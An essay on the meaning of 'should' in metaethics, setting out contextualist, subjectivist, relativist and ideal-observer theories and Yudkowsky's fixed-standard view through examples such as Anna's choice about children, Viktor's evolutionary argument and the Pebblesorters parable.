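# What "should" leaves unsaid: whose goals a normative claim refers to, and how to restate it as a conditional

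## What does a sentence with "should" leave unsaid?

Philosophers call a claim normative if it is about what someone should do, believe or value, and descriptive if it is about how things are. "The bakery closes at six" is descriptive, and "you should go to the bakery before six" is normative. Anyone who makes a normative claim about an action judges the action by a goal, a rule or an ideal, usually without saying which. Someone who tells you to go to the bakery before six may be thinking of your wish for fresh bread, the baker's wish for customers, or a promise you made to a neighbour.

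This usually does no harm, because the listener guesses correctly what was left out. When the listener guesses wrong, two people can argue for a long time about an action while judging it by different standards. One remedy is to replace the "should" with a conditional that states what happens if the agent (whoever is to act) follows a given procedure, and to name the goal that the result serves. One objection is that this leaves out what makes a moral claim moral, which is its hold on people who do not care about the goal. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what could make them true. It also draws on the philosophy of language and on decision theory, the mathematical study of choice.

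### The uses of "should"

"Should" and "ought" are close enough in meaning to treat as one word. "Must" is stronger, as in John Broome's example of a teacher who must put a grade on every exam and ought also to add useful comments (*A Linguistic Turn in the Philosophy of Normativity?*).

One use of "should", unlike the rest, expresses a prediction. A passenger who says "the train should be here by now" means that, given what she knows, the train has probably arrived. She need not think its arrival is a good thing, just as a doctor can say that a patient's swelling should get worse overnight without thinking that would be good. Broome dates the earliest recorded examples of this use with "ought" to the late seventeenth century, some six hundred years after the first clear examples of the other uses.

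In the other uses, the speaker ranks the options by a standard, which may be a goal, a set of values, a code of rules or an ideal. The instrumental use is the clearest. Its standard is an outcome, and the speaker judges an action by whether it tends to bring that outcome about. Gunnar Björnsson (2019) gives an example in *Contextualism in Ethics*: "To open the safe, Jill ought to use a Phillips screwdriver." He points out that someone watching Jill struggle with the safe can leave out "To open the safe" and make the same claim. The speaker doesn't have to want the safe open, and may just be passing on a fact about locks.

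"You should see a dentist about that tooth" is prudential: the standard is the agent's own interest over time, which may have little to do with what she feels like doing now. "You should tell her the truth" is, in most settings, moral. Many other normative claims rest on rules or roles, such as that drivers should keep left in Australia, that doctors ought to be tolerant towards their patients, and that a guest should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. In chess, "you should move the piece you touched" appeals to the rules of tournament play, while "you should castle now" is instrumental, because it is advice on how to win. Both sentences have the same grammar, so a beginner can't use it to tell which standard each one appeals to.

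Besides the standard, speakers leave unsaid which information and which options they are considering. In an example that Björnsson takes from the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, someone watches from above as a man tries to find his way out of a maze. She can truly say that he ought to turn left, because the exit is that way, and also that, given what he knows, he ought to turn right. Both remarks use the same standard, getting out, but they rely on different information. Similarly, a nurse can tell a heroin user that he ought at least to use clean needles without endorsing heroin. She has set aside the option of stopping because he is not going to take it.

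### One meaning or several?

A listener can be unsure what a speaker means by a word for different reasons. "Bank" is ambiguous because it has two unrelated meanings, the side of a river and the place that keeps money. "Tall" has one meaning that the context has to complete. A seven-year-old girl may be tall for her age and short beside a professional basketball player, and the speaker relies on the listener to know which comparison is meant. "Local" works similarly, since a local pub is one near some place that the conversation has already established. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness defines a vague word as one that has borderline cases. A man of 1.8 metres, for example, is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no further measurement or analysis settles the matter. "Tall" is therefore vague as well as relative, and it still has borderline cases after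 the speaker names the comparison group.

How to clarify "should" depends on which of these it resembles. If it were like "bank", a dictionary could list all its meanings, and they need not have anything in common. If it is like "tall", the listener can always ask "by what standard?", and there is no fixed list of answers. If "should" were only vague, that question wouldn't help, and people would have to agree on where to draw a line.

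The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes several tests for whether a word is ambiguous. One is whether a sentence that sounds contradictory can be true. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward but can be true, because "bank" has two meanings. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" can't be true, even though "aunt" leaves open which side of the family she is on. Another test is to use a word once in two senses and see whether the sentence sounds like a joke, as "the colours and the feathers are light" does. "The parcel should arrive today, and so should your apology" sounds a little like a joke too, which is some evidence that the predictive "should" has a separate meaning from the other uses. But these tests are not conclusive. If James wants to meet a man who is tall for a philosopher and Jane wants to meet a man who is tall for a jockey, "James and Jane want to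 meet a tall man" also sounds slightly off, yet nobody concludes that "tall" has two meanings.

Similar verbs provide better evidence that the two uses of "ought" are related. "Drivers must look in the mirror before turning right" states a rule, and "there must be life somewhere else in the universe" draws a conclusion from evidence. "May" has the same pair of uses. If "ought" had acquired its two uses by accident, as "bank" did, the same accident would have had to happen to several other words. Mark Schroeder (2010), in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, cites this pattern, together with evidence from other languages, as a serious difficulty for the view that the two uses are a coincidence. The standard theory in linguistics, due largely to Angelika Kratzer, accordingly gives "ought" a single meaning with gaps for the context to fill. Broome compares it to "she", which is not ambiguous although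 it refers to different women on different occasions. In Kratzer's theory, even the predictive use involves a ranking, with possibilities ordered by how likely they are. But that ranking doesn't depend on anyone's goals, so a predictive "ought" still doesn't imply that anything is better.

Schroeder thinks that one meaning of "ought" is not enough. He describes Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, his job and his health insurance, and needs expensive treatment for kidney disease. If there is any justice, Larry ought to win the lottery. But if Larry asks a friend what he ought to do, "win the lottery" would not answer his question. Larry is using the deliberative "ought", which settles what to advise him, ends his deliberation, covers only what is in his power, and makes him accountable if he does otherwise. Schroeder takes this "ought" to relate a person to an action. The evaluative "ought",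 as in "there ought to be world peace", applies to a whole state of affairs and needs no agent. On his view, the two kinds of claim differ in structure, so a change of standard alone would not explain the difference.

Schroeder may well be right, but that would make little difference to the problem of the unnamed standard, because ranking states of affairs and ranking Larry's options both require a standard. "Should" is thus much more like "tall" than like "bank", though it may have two or three distinct senses. Contextualism is the view that a "should" sentence states a complete claim only once the context has supplied a standard. This view is hard to deny for everyday uses, but Björnsson stresses that extending it to moral claims is a further step, which some who accept the everyday cases refuse to take.

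### Hume's gap and Kant's imperatives

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move without notice from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be. He wanted them to explain how the second kind of claim follows from the first. Philosophers now usually state his point as the thesis that no set of purely descriptive premises entails a normative conclusion, apart from logical trivialities. Take the argument "the ice is two centimetres thick, and ice that thin breaks under an adult, so you should not walk on it". It is invalid without a premise such as "you should avoid falling through", which people usually leave out because it is so obvious. In cases like this, the missing premise is the unnamed standard.

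In a well-known counterexample, John Searle argued that if Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay him, because making a promise means placing oneself under an obligation. The inference seems sound if "ought" refers to what the rules of promising require, but it leaves open why anyone should care about those rules.

Immanuel Kant distinguished two kinds of imperative, by which he meant, among other things, a statement that someone ought to do something. A hypothetical imperative holds because of an end that the agent has or might have. A categorical imperative is supposed to hold whatever the agent's ends are. Philippa Foot's 1972 paper *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* shows how varied the hypothetical kind is. A man who wants his coffee hot should warm the jug, and one who wants to be a respectable philosopher should get up in the mornings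 and work, even on mornings when the thought of being one doesn't appeal to him. Foot follows Kant in putting prudence in the same class. This grouping is mostly a convenience, and a smoker who does not care whether he lives to seventy is an awkward case for it.

Foot distinguishes two uses of "should" by asking when a speaker has to take it back. If you tell a traveller that he should catch a certain train because you believe he is going home, you withdraw the advice when you learn that he has decided to go somewhere else. But if the secretary of a club tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room, and the member replies that he is resigning tomorrow and cares nothing for his reputation there, the secretary does not have to take it back, because the club's rule is enough to support it. A moral "should" works like the secretary's, since a liar cannot refute "you should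 tell her the truth" by showing that lying suits him. By this test, morality falls on the same side as etiquette and club rules. Kant thought that moral requirements have a special dignity and necessity, but Foot observes that the way people use "should" does not give them any.

Decision theory adds two terms for stating a standard and its application precisely. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes by how far they satisfy given values. A decision procedure is a rule that takes an agent's situation and returns an action. Imagine a traveller who gives 10 to arriving on time, 6 to arriving late and 0 to not arriving. The express is punctual when it runs, but the company cancels it half the time and no later train will get him there. The slow train always runs and always arrives late. One possible procedure is to weight each outcome's number by its probability, add up, and take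 the option with the highest total, which decision theorists call its expected utility:

- express: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- slow train: 1 × 6 = 6

The procedure returns the slow train. If he is going to a wedding, and arriving late is worth only 2 to him, the same procedure returns the express. A different procedure, "take the fastest train on the timetable", returns the express in both cases because it doesn't use the numbers. "You should take the slow train" can therefore depend on both a set of values and a way of choosing, and a person who rejects the advice may be rejecting either.

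### What the word means, and whether one standard is privileged

Whether some standard outranks the others is a separate question. Broome illustrates it with a conversation at a cheese tasting. One taster tells another that he ought to try a certain cheese because he would love it. The second agrees that he would, but asks whether he really ought to. The first replies that, as far as his health goes, of course he ought not. But the second already knows about both the pleasure and the risk, and is asking what he ought to do in view of both. Broome holds that this is a perfectly good question, about what philosophers call the final or all-things-considered "ought", and that it is the question moral philosophers mainly care about, though he grants that the ordinary English word takes its standard from the context.

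People who agree about how the word works can thus disagree about the standards. According to Björnsson, Wedgwood and J. L. Mackie both treat "ought" as dependent on context but deny that the fundamental standard of moral judgements varies between speakers. Foot holds that the moral "should" works like the "should" of etiquette, and concludes that morality has no better claim than etiquette to be categorical. Her reason is that a person can ask why he should do what morality requires, and telling him that he "should" does not answer the question.

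Knowing which standard a "should" refers to also doesn't show that anyone is bound by that standard. Suppose a community used "should" only for the rules of chess. Its members would never need to ask which standard a speaker had in mind, but that wouldn't show that anyone has to play chess. Philosophers say a standard has authority when it binds an agent whether or not the agent cares about it, and even a complete definition of "should" wouldn't establish that.

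## Whose goals or standards can a "should" refer to?

Take the sentence "Anna should have children". Suppose that Anna is thirty-three, married, and second in command of a research ship. She spends seven months of the year at sea, hopes to become a captain, and doesn't want a child. Her father, Viktor, longs for grandchildren. Their parish teaches that married couples owe it children. But if Anna knew what another ten years at sea would be like, and could vividly imagine bringing up a child of her own, she would want one.

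These facts stay the same in every row of the table below, and only the standard changes.

| Standard | What decides the matter | "Anna should have children" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's present goals | She wants a command and no child | False |
| The speaker's goals, if Viktor is speaking | He wants grandchildren | True |
| The parish's code | Married couples owe the parish children | True |
| What natural selection favoured | Traits whose bearers left more descendants | True |
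| What most living people want | Let us say they want such choices left to the person concerned | False |
| What people would want on reflection | Nobody has found out | Unknown |
| What Anna would want if fully informed | She would want a child | True |

If Carla, a shipmate who would hate to lose Anna, says the same sentence, it is false relative to the speaker's goals. A speaker's standard can also differ from the speaker's wishes. Viktor may believe that a grown woman should live as she likes. He then judges the sentence by Anna's standard, which makes it false, even though he would be delighted if she had a child.

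A speaker may also report a standard without endorsing it, as with Jill's safe. In an example from Silk's *Metaethical Contextualism* (2017), someone says that Dwayne has to be home by ten because of his parents' rules, but the speaker adds that, in Dwayne's place, he would stay out. The theories below are about uses in which the speaker endorses the standard.

### Three standards of the species

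People who appeal to "the species" may have any of three standards in mind. One is based on natural selection, the process in which some heritable traits become common because their bearers leave more descendants. The process has no goals, so a person who wants a standard from it has to supply one, by treating more descendants as better. By that standard, Anna should not stop at two children, and every healthy man should donate to as many sperm banks as will accept him. Few people who cite evolution in an argument about parenthood accept these conclusions.

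What most people want is a separate question, and a survey could answer it if it asked whether they want Anna to have children. Even if most people want children of their own, they don't necessarily want Anna to have any, and most of them have never heard of her.

It is harder to find out what human beings would want on reflection. They might want more births after thinking about who will look after the old, or fewer after thinking about crowding, and they might disagree with each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, would reserve the word "should" for a fixed standard close to this one.

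Philosophers have mostly defended standards that belong to individuals or to groups smaller than the species. In *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism*, Suikkanen sorts their theories by whether the standard belongs to the agent or to the person judging, whether it belongs to an individual or a community, and whether it consists of people's actual attitudes or the attitudes they would have if they were better informed and more coherent. These distinctions can be combined freely, which gives eight possible standards, not counting any that refer to the whole species.

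### The agent's goals

One reason to judge Anna's choice by her own goals is that she has to act, and a "should" that appeals to nothing she cares about gives her no reason to act. Gilbert Harman made a claim of this kind in his 1975 paper *Moral Relativism Defended*, but only about what he called inner judgments, such as "he ought not to have done it" or "it was wrong of him to do it". Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, describes Harman's main example, in which an employee of Murder, Incorporated has orders to kill a bank manager named Bernard J. Ortcutt. We can call this man a criminal and send the police after him. But according to Harman, it would be a misuse of language to tell him that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, because that would imply that he gives our moral considerations some weight, and he gives them none. Harman also tried a similar case on his students, about invulnerable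 Martians who do not care about human beings and have no reason not to harm them.

Foot's club secretary did not have to take back her "should" when the member said he cared nothing for the club, but Harman thinks a moral speaker would have to in such a case. Still, his standard is partly the group's, because he believes inner judgments rest on an agreement in intentions among its members, so Silk lists him with the defenders of a group standard.

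Lomasky replies that telling the killer he ought not to kill Ortcutt is pointless, but that the sentence makes perfect sense. Telling a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian would be senseless, because a car cannot respond to any judgment. But if someone told the killer, "We all have our jobs to do, so you ought to go and get it over with", he would understand and probably agree. And if "you ought to kill Ortcutt" makes sense when said to him, so should its denial. Lomasky also imagines talking about the killer to an earnest follower of Kant who hates murder but thinks that people must honour their contracts. Telling this man "he ought not to kill Ortcutt" would have a point, because it might change his mind. Since the sentence is about the same killer, it must make sense to say it about him.

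In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) objects that on Harman's view, people powerful and selfish enough to need nobody's cooperation have no moral obligations. Harman can answer that we can still say plenty about them, including that they are dangerous and that we should stop them. Whether that is enough depends on what one wants from the word "obligation". Lomasky's reply to Harman's claim about language is good, but it does not show that the killer has any reason to listen.

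Bernard Williams considers whether a desire based on a false belief gives a person a reason to act in *Internal and external reasons* (1981). He writes about reasons and leaves "ought" aside, because he finds the relation between the two obscure. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. If the man mixed it with tonic and drank it, his desire and his belief would explain why, and he would be acting rationally relative to his belief. Williams nevertheless says that the man has no reason to drink it, and only thinks that he has. He concludes that a desire gives the agent no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to think that the action would satisfy it. He adds that people can have reasons they don't know about, because they are ignorant of some fact close at hand.

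The standard, then, is the agent's motivations, corrected for error, plus any the agent could reach by deliberating from them. Williams counts desires, loyalties, projects and patterns of feeling among these motivations, and he stresses that they need not be selfish. If Anna avoids having a child only because she wrongly believes the shipping company never promotes mothers, her ambition gives her no reason to stay childless.

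Williams calls a reason external if the agent is supposed to have it whatever his motivations are. His example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Suppose they say that there is a reason for him to join anyway. Williams argues that a reason must be something a person could act on, so it must be able to explain an action. A reason that holds whatever Owen's motives are cannot do this by itself. Owen would have to come to believe in it and acquire a new motive by deliberating correctly, not by being carried away by his family's speeches. But deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If it could lead from those to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. Williams concludes that external reason statements are false, incoherent,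 or a misleading way of saying something else.

On this view, a man who needs medicine but has no interest in his health has no reason to take it. Williams accepts this uncomfortable consequence, but notes that it holds only if the man's indifference doesn't rest on a false belief and would survive deliberation. Usually, when we tell such a man that he has a reason to take his medicine, we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. We may also call him imprudent, just as we may call other people selfish or cruel. But if Williams is right, we can't accuse him of being irrational, an accusation Williams calls "bluff".

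### The speaker's standard

James Dreier argued in *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990) that the standard is the speaker's own. His premise is internalism, the thesis that nobody can accept a moral judgment without having some motive to act on it. If a man says that lying is wrong but lies without reluctance whenever it suits him, other people doubt that he means it. The agent's goals don't explain this doubt, since the man may have been talking about somebody else's lies. But if "wrong" refers to what the speaker is against, then anyone who uses the word sincerely has a motive to act on the judgment.

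On an older and simpler version of this view, "eating meat is wrong" means "I disapprove of eating meat". On Dreier's version, the speaker's attitude determines which property "wrong" picks out, but the claim is not about the speaker. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, explains this using a distinction that David Kaplan drew for words like "here" and "I". Such a word has a character, a function that takes the context of speaking and returns a content, or what the speaker has said. The character of "here" returns the place where the speaker is, and the character of "wrong" returns whatever property of actions the speaker's moral outlook condemns. Suikkanen illustrates this with Peter, who approves only of actions that maximise happiness, and Julia, who approves only of what a fully virtuous person would do. When they say that eating meat is wrong,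 Peter is saying that it does not maximise happiness, and Julia is saying that a fully virtuous person would not eat meat.

The newer version avoids an objection to the older one. If "wrong" means "I disapprove", then boiling babies alive would not be wrong if the speaker came to approve of it. On the newer version, the speaker's actual outlook fixes which property "wrong" refers to, and boiling babies would still have that property in a world where she approved of it. "Here" works the same way. When a woman in Leeds says, "If I had gone to Rome today, it would still be raining here", she means in Leeds.

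Crooked Timber's *Moral Subjectivism* (2003) raises a difficulty about reported speech. In its example, Mr Bigot says that homosexuality is wrong, and Brian correctly reports, "Mr Bigot said that homosexuality is wrong." But what a word like "I" refers to usually depends on who is reporting. If Mr Bigot says "I am tired", Brian cannot report this as "Mr Bigot said that I am tired". So if "wrong" worked like "I", Brian's report would mean that Mr Bigot said Brian disapproves of homosexuality, and it would be false.

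A defender can reply that some context-dependent words are less rigid than "I". If Ken rings from Perth and says that he is in a local pub, a friend in London can report that Ken is in a local pub, and listeners will understand that the pub is in Perth. "Wrong" may work like "local". The reply seems sound, but it makes the theory less simple, because the defender has to say when the standard comes from the original speaker and when it comes from the person reporting.

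### The community's code

If "should" refers to the speaker's own standard, it is also hard to see how Viktor and Carla contradict each other about Anna, a problem that goes back to G. E. Moore. A shared standard seems to handle this better. David Wong and David Copp both hold that the standard comes from the speaker's community, though Copp counts only a code that is justified for that community. On this view, two parish members who argue about Anna are disagreeing about what the parish's code requires, and at most one of them is right.

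The variety of moral codes has also persuaded people of this view. Suikkanen retells a story from Herodotus about the Persian king Darius, who was amazed to find that Greeks burned the bodies of their fathers out of respect, while the Callatians ate theirs for the same reason. Anyone who thinks there is a single correct code has to say that one of these peoples was better at working out what is right, and they usually choose the people most like themselves. Many find this explanation smug and prefer to say that each community has a code that suits it. Suikkanen points out that the variety alone doesn't prove them right.

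Silk identifies a problem with taking the standard to be shared. Suppose Alice tells Bert, "Morally speaking, Sally must give to charity." If she is talking about the norms of a group that includes Bert, she needs to know what Bert and the others accept. She may have no idea, yet she seems entitled to her opinion. If she is talking only about her own norms, she is entitled to it, but then it is unclear what Bert is denying when he answers "no".

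A more serious problem is that people belong to several communities. Suikkanen's *Contextualism, Moral Disagreement, and Proposition Clouds* discusses a case that Russ Shafer-Landau took from real life. A young woman in France escaped from her family, who were about to force her to undergo a clitoridectomy, and later won a lawsuit against them. She thought of herself as a member of French society and also belonged to an Algerian immigrant community. Suppose she said, "What they are doing to me is wrong!" Her statement was true by the conventional French code but might have been false by the other community's. Whether her family were doing wrong is a serious moral question, and it would be a poor answer to stipulate that "wrong" always refers to the code of the larger society, or of the smaller one, or of whichever the speaker chooses.

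Suikkanen replies that the context often fails to select one code, and that the speaker then puts forward a "cloud" of propositions, one for each code in play. Her listeners should respond to whichever propositions they need to accept or reject to coordinate what everyone does. This explains how a conversation can go on without a settled standard, but it does not tell the young woman which code to live by. Nor would it help Anna, whose shipmates have a code quite unlike the parish's.

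### The judge who knows everything relevant

Anna, Viktor and the parish can all be wrong about the facts, so several philosophers refer instead to what someone would want under better conditions. Peter Railton held that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. David Lewis defined a value as something we would be disposed to want to want if we had imagined it as fully as possible. Michael Smith, in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, called a state of affairs desirable if people would want it for its own sake once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Such people have no relevant false beliefs or gaps in their knowledge, they have vividly imagined the possibilities, and their desires are general and fit together.

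Smith treats the improved person as an adviser, not a model to copy. A fully informed Anna would not bother to read a book about looking after babies, because she would already know what was in it. But she might well want the actual Anna to read it.

These conditions still allow two well-informed people to want different things, so Smith (1994) also required that they agree. On his proposal, something is desirable only if every possible person whose desires met these conditions would want it. Agreement among actual people isn't enough, because even if everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, there could have been people who wanted something else.

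He now admits that his argument for this fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, called Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find good grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. Saying that one of them made a mistake by missing what is really desirable would assume the agreement that the argument was meant to prove, because what is really desirable was supposed to be whatever ideal reasoners agree on.

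Smith's newer argument starts from the idea that some kinds of things have their own standard. In his example, parasites live off their hosts, so we can rank them by how well they do it. Smith thinks we can also rank agents by how well they know and do what they have reason to do, and he believes moral obligations for every reflective agent follow from this. He still has a lot to prove, because a tapeworm can be an excellent parasite without its host having any reason to want it to do well.

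A "should" can also refer to an ideal judge without assuming that all ideal judges would agree. Evers notes in *Subjectivist Theories of Normative Language* that Williams and Harman take this view, since they allow people to differ even when their information and reasoning are faultless. The ideal judge is then an improved version of one particular person. For example, full information would lead Anna to want a child but might leave Carla still uninterested.

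### The writer of the claim and the maker of the agent

"The author's goals" is an ambiguous phrase, because an author may be the person who wrote the claim or the person who made the agent. Suppose that Mei writes a chess program so that her elderly uncle can have a pleasant game in the evenings. Nothing in the code mentions pleasure. For each legal move, the program estimates the chance of winning, and it plays the move with the highest estimate. One evening it assigns these estimates to three moves:

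- a queen sacrifice, which forces checkmate in three moves: 1.0
- an exchange of queens, which leads to a simple ending: 0.9
- a quiet rook move, which lets the uncle play on happily for another hour: 0.8

Mei wrote a chess program, and in one game it plays a sacrifice. A columnist covering the game for beginners who are studying endings comments, "The program should exchange queens." She is right if "should" refers to her readers' needs, as she intends, but wrong if it refers to the program's own ranking of moves. If it refers to Mei's goals, the program should have made a rook move instead. The columnist is the author of the claim and Mei is the author of the program, so a reader who is told that the move should serve "the author's goals" cannot tell which move that is.

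Mei can reasonably complain that the program should play more gently, because the code she wrote doesn't do what she wanted. She can fix it by changing how the program scores moves, but until she does, her purpose has no part in how the program chooses. People can have makers with purposes too. Perhaps Viktor became a father partly to have grandchildren one day. If he says that Anna should have children, his part in creating her does not make his goal hers.

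### An argument that changes its standard

Viktor might leave his own wishes out of it and appeal to evolution:

1. Natural selection made us want children, because people who wanted them left more descendants.
2. We should do what natural selection made us want to do.
3. So Anna should have children.

The argument contains an error before the word "should" appears. "Us" in the first line can only mean most people, and Anna doesn't want children. Even if she had some desire for them, and the first line were true of her too, the conclusion would still depend on which standard "should" refers to.

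If "should" means "should, in order to leave more descendants", the second line is true at least in this case, since acting on a wish for children tends to produce descendants. The conclusion is then that Anna should have children in order to leave more descendants. She can agree with that and still go back to sea. If "should" refers to Anna's own goals, the conclusion would give her a reason to change her plans. But the second line would then mean that acting on an inherited wish always serves her goals, which is false because she wants a command more than she wants to follow her wish for children.

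Viktor's argument seems to work because the listener accepts the second line by the standard of descendants, then hears the conclusion by the standard of Anna's goals. It fails at the step from the second line to the third. The mistake is the same as arguing that because banks lend money and the river has a bank, the river's bank must lend money. It is harder to notice here because "should", unlike "bank", does not have two unrelated meanings, and each line sounds right on its own.

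Lomasky makes a related point about the suggestion that natural selection explains why people think harming others is worse than failing to help them. A practice can have both a genetic basis and a justification, but finding its genetic basis does not justify it.

Viktor could make the argument valid by adding that Anna wants as many descendants as possible, but that is false. He would do better to argue that she would want a child if she were fully informed, and that she should do what she would then want. In this story, she would want one. Evolution might provide some evidence of this, if the wish for children is so widespread that many people who thought they lacked it later found that they had it. But Viktor would then be predicting what Anna would want, and to support that he would need to know about her and about people like her who did and didn't have children.

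## Can the word be reserved for one fixed set of values?

Anna could ask Viktor which standard he means each time he says "should". In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), the culmination of a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky instead proposes reserving the word for one standard and using other words for the rest. On his view, Viktor and Carla both use "should" to ask whether one particular set of values favours Anna's having children, and that set is the same whoever is speaking and whoever has to act.

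### From the outcome back to the action

Yudkowsky gives the example of a train heading for a child on the tracks. A switch would stop the train, a string would flip the switch, and a button would pull the string. If we should flip the switch, we should pull the string and therefore press the button, as long as none of this has other effects that matter. "Should" passes backward from an outcome to whatever would bring it about. We can easily imagine people valuing different outcomes, but it is much harder to make sense of a morality in which we should save the child, should not flip the switch, should pull the string and should not press the button. Yudkowsky thinks this holds for moralities of duty too, because anyone with a duty to save the child has a duty to press the button.

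A simple planning program works the same way. Suppose an engineer builds a machine to save children and gives it a model of the railway. It plans in three steps:

1. It starts from the actions open to it and labels every situation they could lead to as "reachable".
2. It starts from the situations in which the child lives and works backward, labelling every situation that leads to one of them as "leads to child living".
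3. Where the two labels meet, they mark out a path from a present action to the child's survival, and the machine carries out that action.

The second label has the same role in this machine that "should" has for us. The machine would behave the same if the engineer had given that label a nonsense name.

Whether the label applies to an action is a matter of fact, even if nobody performs the action. If jumping in the air and stamping would each save the child, and the machine stamps, it is still true that jumping would have worked. Yudkowsky compares the label to a remainder in division. If people's brains automatically sorted groups of objects by the remainder after dividing by five, 17 pebbles would look to them like 2 pebbles. The remainder is not an extra ingredient in the pebbles, as an electric charge would be, but someone who says that 17 leaves a remainder of 3 is still wrong. Yudkowsky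 thinks rightness is also a property that we compute and can get wrong.

### What the word stands for in human beings

Showing that an action leads to an outcome that should happen doesn't explain why the outcome should happen. A robber can argue that you should hand over your wallet because he will then have your money, which he should have. His argument depends on the claim that he should have your money, which he hasn't justified.

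The engineer chose the rescue machine's starting point. According to Yudkowsky, the starting point in human beings is an enormous computation that covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether there was justice, and much else. "Should" stands for this computation. Nobody can write it down, partly because it is so large and partly because people use it without knowing what is in it, just as they use their neurons without being able to list them.

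The computation also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. So our present values only approximate the ones that "should" refers to, and two people who argue about what is right are comparing approximations. Yudkowsky's usual example of such a change of mind is slavery, since people came to value lives that their ancestors had not valued.

Yudkowsky would reject the second line of Viktor's argument, because he does not say that we should obey our intuitions or do what evolution made us want to do. If a man says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that this is his moral intuition, Yudkowsky replies that no general rule requires anyone to follow intuitions. The man needs an ordinary moral argument, and there is a good one against him, that a marriage between consenting adults hurts nobody. But what counts as a good argument also depends on the computation.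 Yudkowsky admits that this is circular but sees no way to avoid it, because we can only examine our values by using the values we have.

Yudkowsky explains how the word stays fixed by borrowing a distinction from programming between two-place functions, which take two inputs, and one-place functions, which take one. "Sexy" can be a two-place function of an admirer and the person admired, or a one-place function that applies one particular admirer's taste to everybody. Contextualists treat "should" as needing a standard as well as an action. Yudkowsky treats the standard as part of the word, so only the action and its circumstances need to be specified.

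He tests this by imagining that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. If "right" meant "whatever I want at the time", killing would become right once he swallowed the pill. On his account it stays wrong. He might kill someone, but something other than morality would be controlling what he did.

This verdict is sensible, but it doesn't show that everyone shares a standard. In Dreier's theory, each speaker's actual outlook sets the standard, even for imaginary cases. The theory therefore implies the same verdict, even though speakers' outlooks can differ.

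### Paperclips and pebbles

At the end of *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky considers a mind that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. Human moral arguments would not move it. He later explained that such a mind could agree with us about what it should do, because "should" refers to a computation whose results the mind could work out. It could accept that it should save the child on the tracks and go on making paperclips, because it would not care about doing what it should.

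He also invented a species that cares about heaps of pebbles. In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), the Pebblesorters agree that the most important thing in the world is to build correct heaps and scatter incorrect ones, but they can't say what makes a heap correct. Their early heaps had 23 or 29 pebbles. A leader named Biko built a heap of 91, which his followers copied for centuries, until educated Pebblesorters rejected it. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, and even the side that favoured 1,957 reluctantly gave in.

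The Pebblesorters approve of heaps with a prime number of pebbles, though they have not worked out that this is their rule. Neither 91 (7 × 13) nor 1,957 (19 × 103) is prime, so Biko was wrong by a standard that he already held but could not state. Some of their philosophers, the Heap Relativists, wrongly conclude from the long history of quarrels that only fashion makes a heap of 91 incorrect. On Yudkowsky's account, humans also argue, and sometimes make progress, about a standard that nobody can write down.

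The parable is also a warning about artificial intelligence. Most Pebblesorters believe that any machine that was clever enough would see that a heap of 8 is incorrect. They think that if Biko had built a machine to make heaps of 91, it would have corrected its goal as it grew more intelligent. But a machine with that goal could know that 91 is 7 × 13 and have no reason to stop. One reader objected that a clever machine with instructions to make "correct" heaps would discover that its makers meant primes. That may be true, but Biko's machine would have instructions to make heaps of 91.

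Yudkowsky writes "p-should" for the Pebblesorters' standard. A human can agree that Pebblesorters p-should break up a heap of 91 pebbles, and a Pebblesorter can agree that nobody should bother. In his view, the two don't disagree, because they are answering different questions, one about what is right and the other about prime numbers. They might still fight over the pebbles, and philosophers dispute whether two parties can disagree without sharing a question.

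### The argument on LessWrong

In November 2009, *a less wrong singularity article*, a post on the community blog LessWrong, asked readers to help write up Yudkowsky's views on artificial intelligence for an academic journal. It suggested citing a thesis by Joshua Greene, who denies that there are moral facts. One reader doubted that Yudkowsky would cite Greene's view with approval. Yudkowsky confirmed the doubt and said that "should" statements are true or false, although very few possible minds care which they are. A long argument about the word followed.

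The commenter RobinZ asked whether the argument was just about a definition. Yudkowsky agreed that it was, but said the definition has consequences. People already connect "should" with being right and good. He thinks that if they also use it for whatever aliens or machines aim at, they will form false expectations about how those beings work and may begin to feel differently about their own morality.

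He illustrated this by imagining a community that used "true" for whatever is recorded in the Koran. We would keep "true" for what we had always meant by it and say "recorded in the Koran" when we meant that, rather than conclude that truth comes in several versions. He wanted people to treat "should" the same way, and to say "maximises paperclips" when they meant that.

The comparison explains his proposal well but does little to support it. A paperclip maximiser needs to know which wire is live as much as an electrician does, so beings with different aims have a use for the same notion of truth, but they have no such use for a shared ranking of outcomes. The critics also claimed that "should" works more like "local" than like "true", and the comparison assumes that they are wrong.

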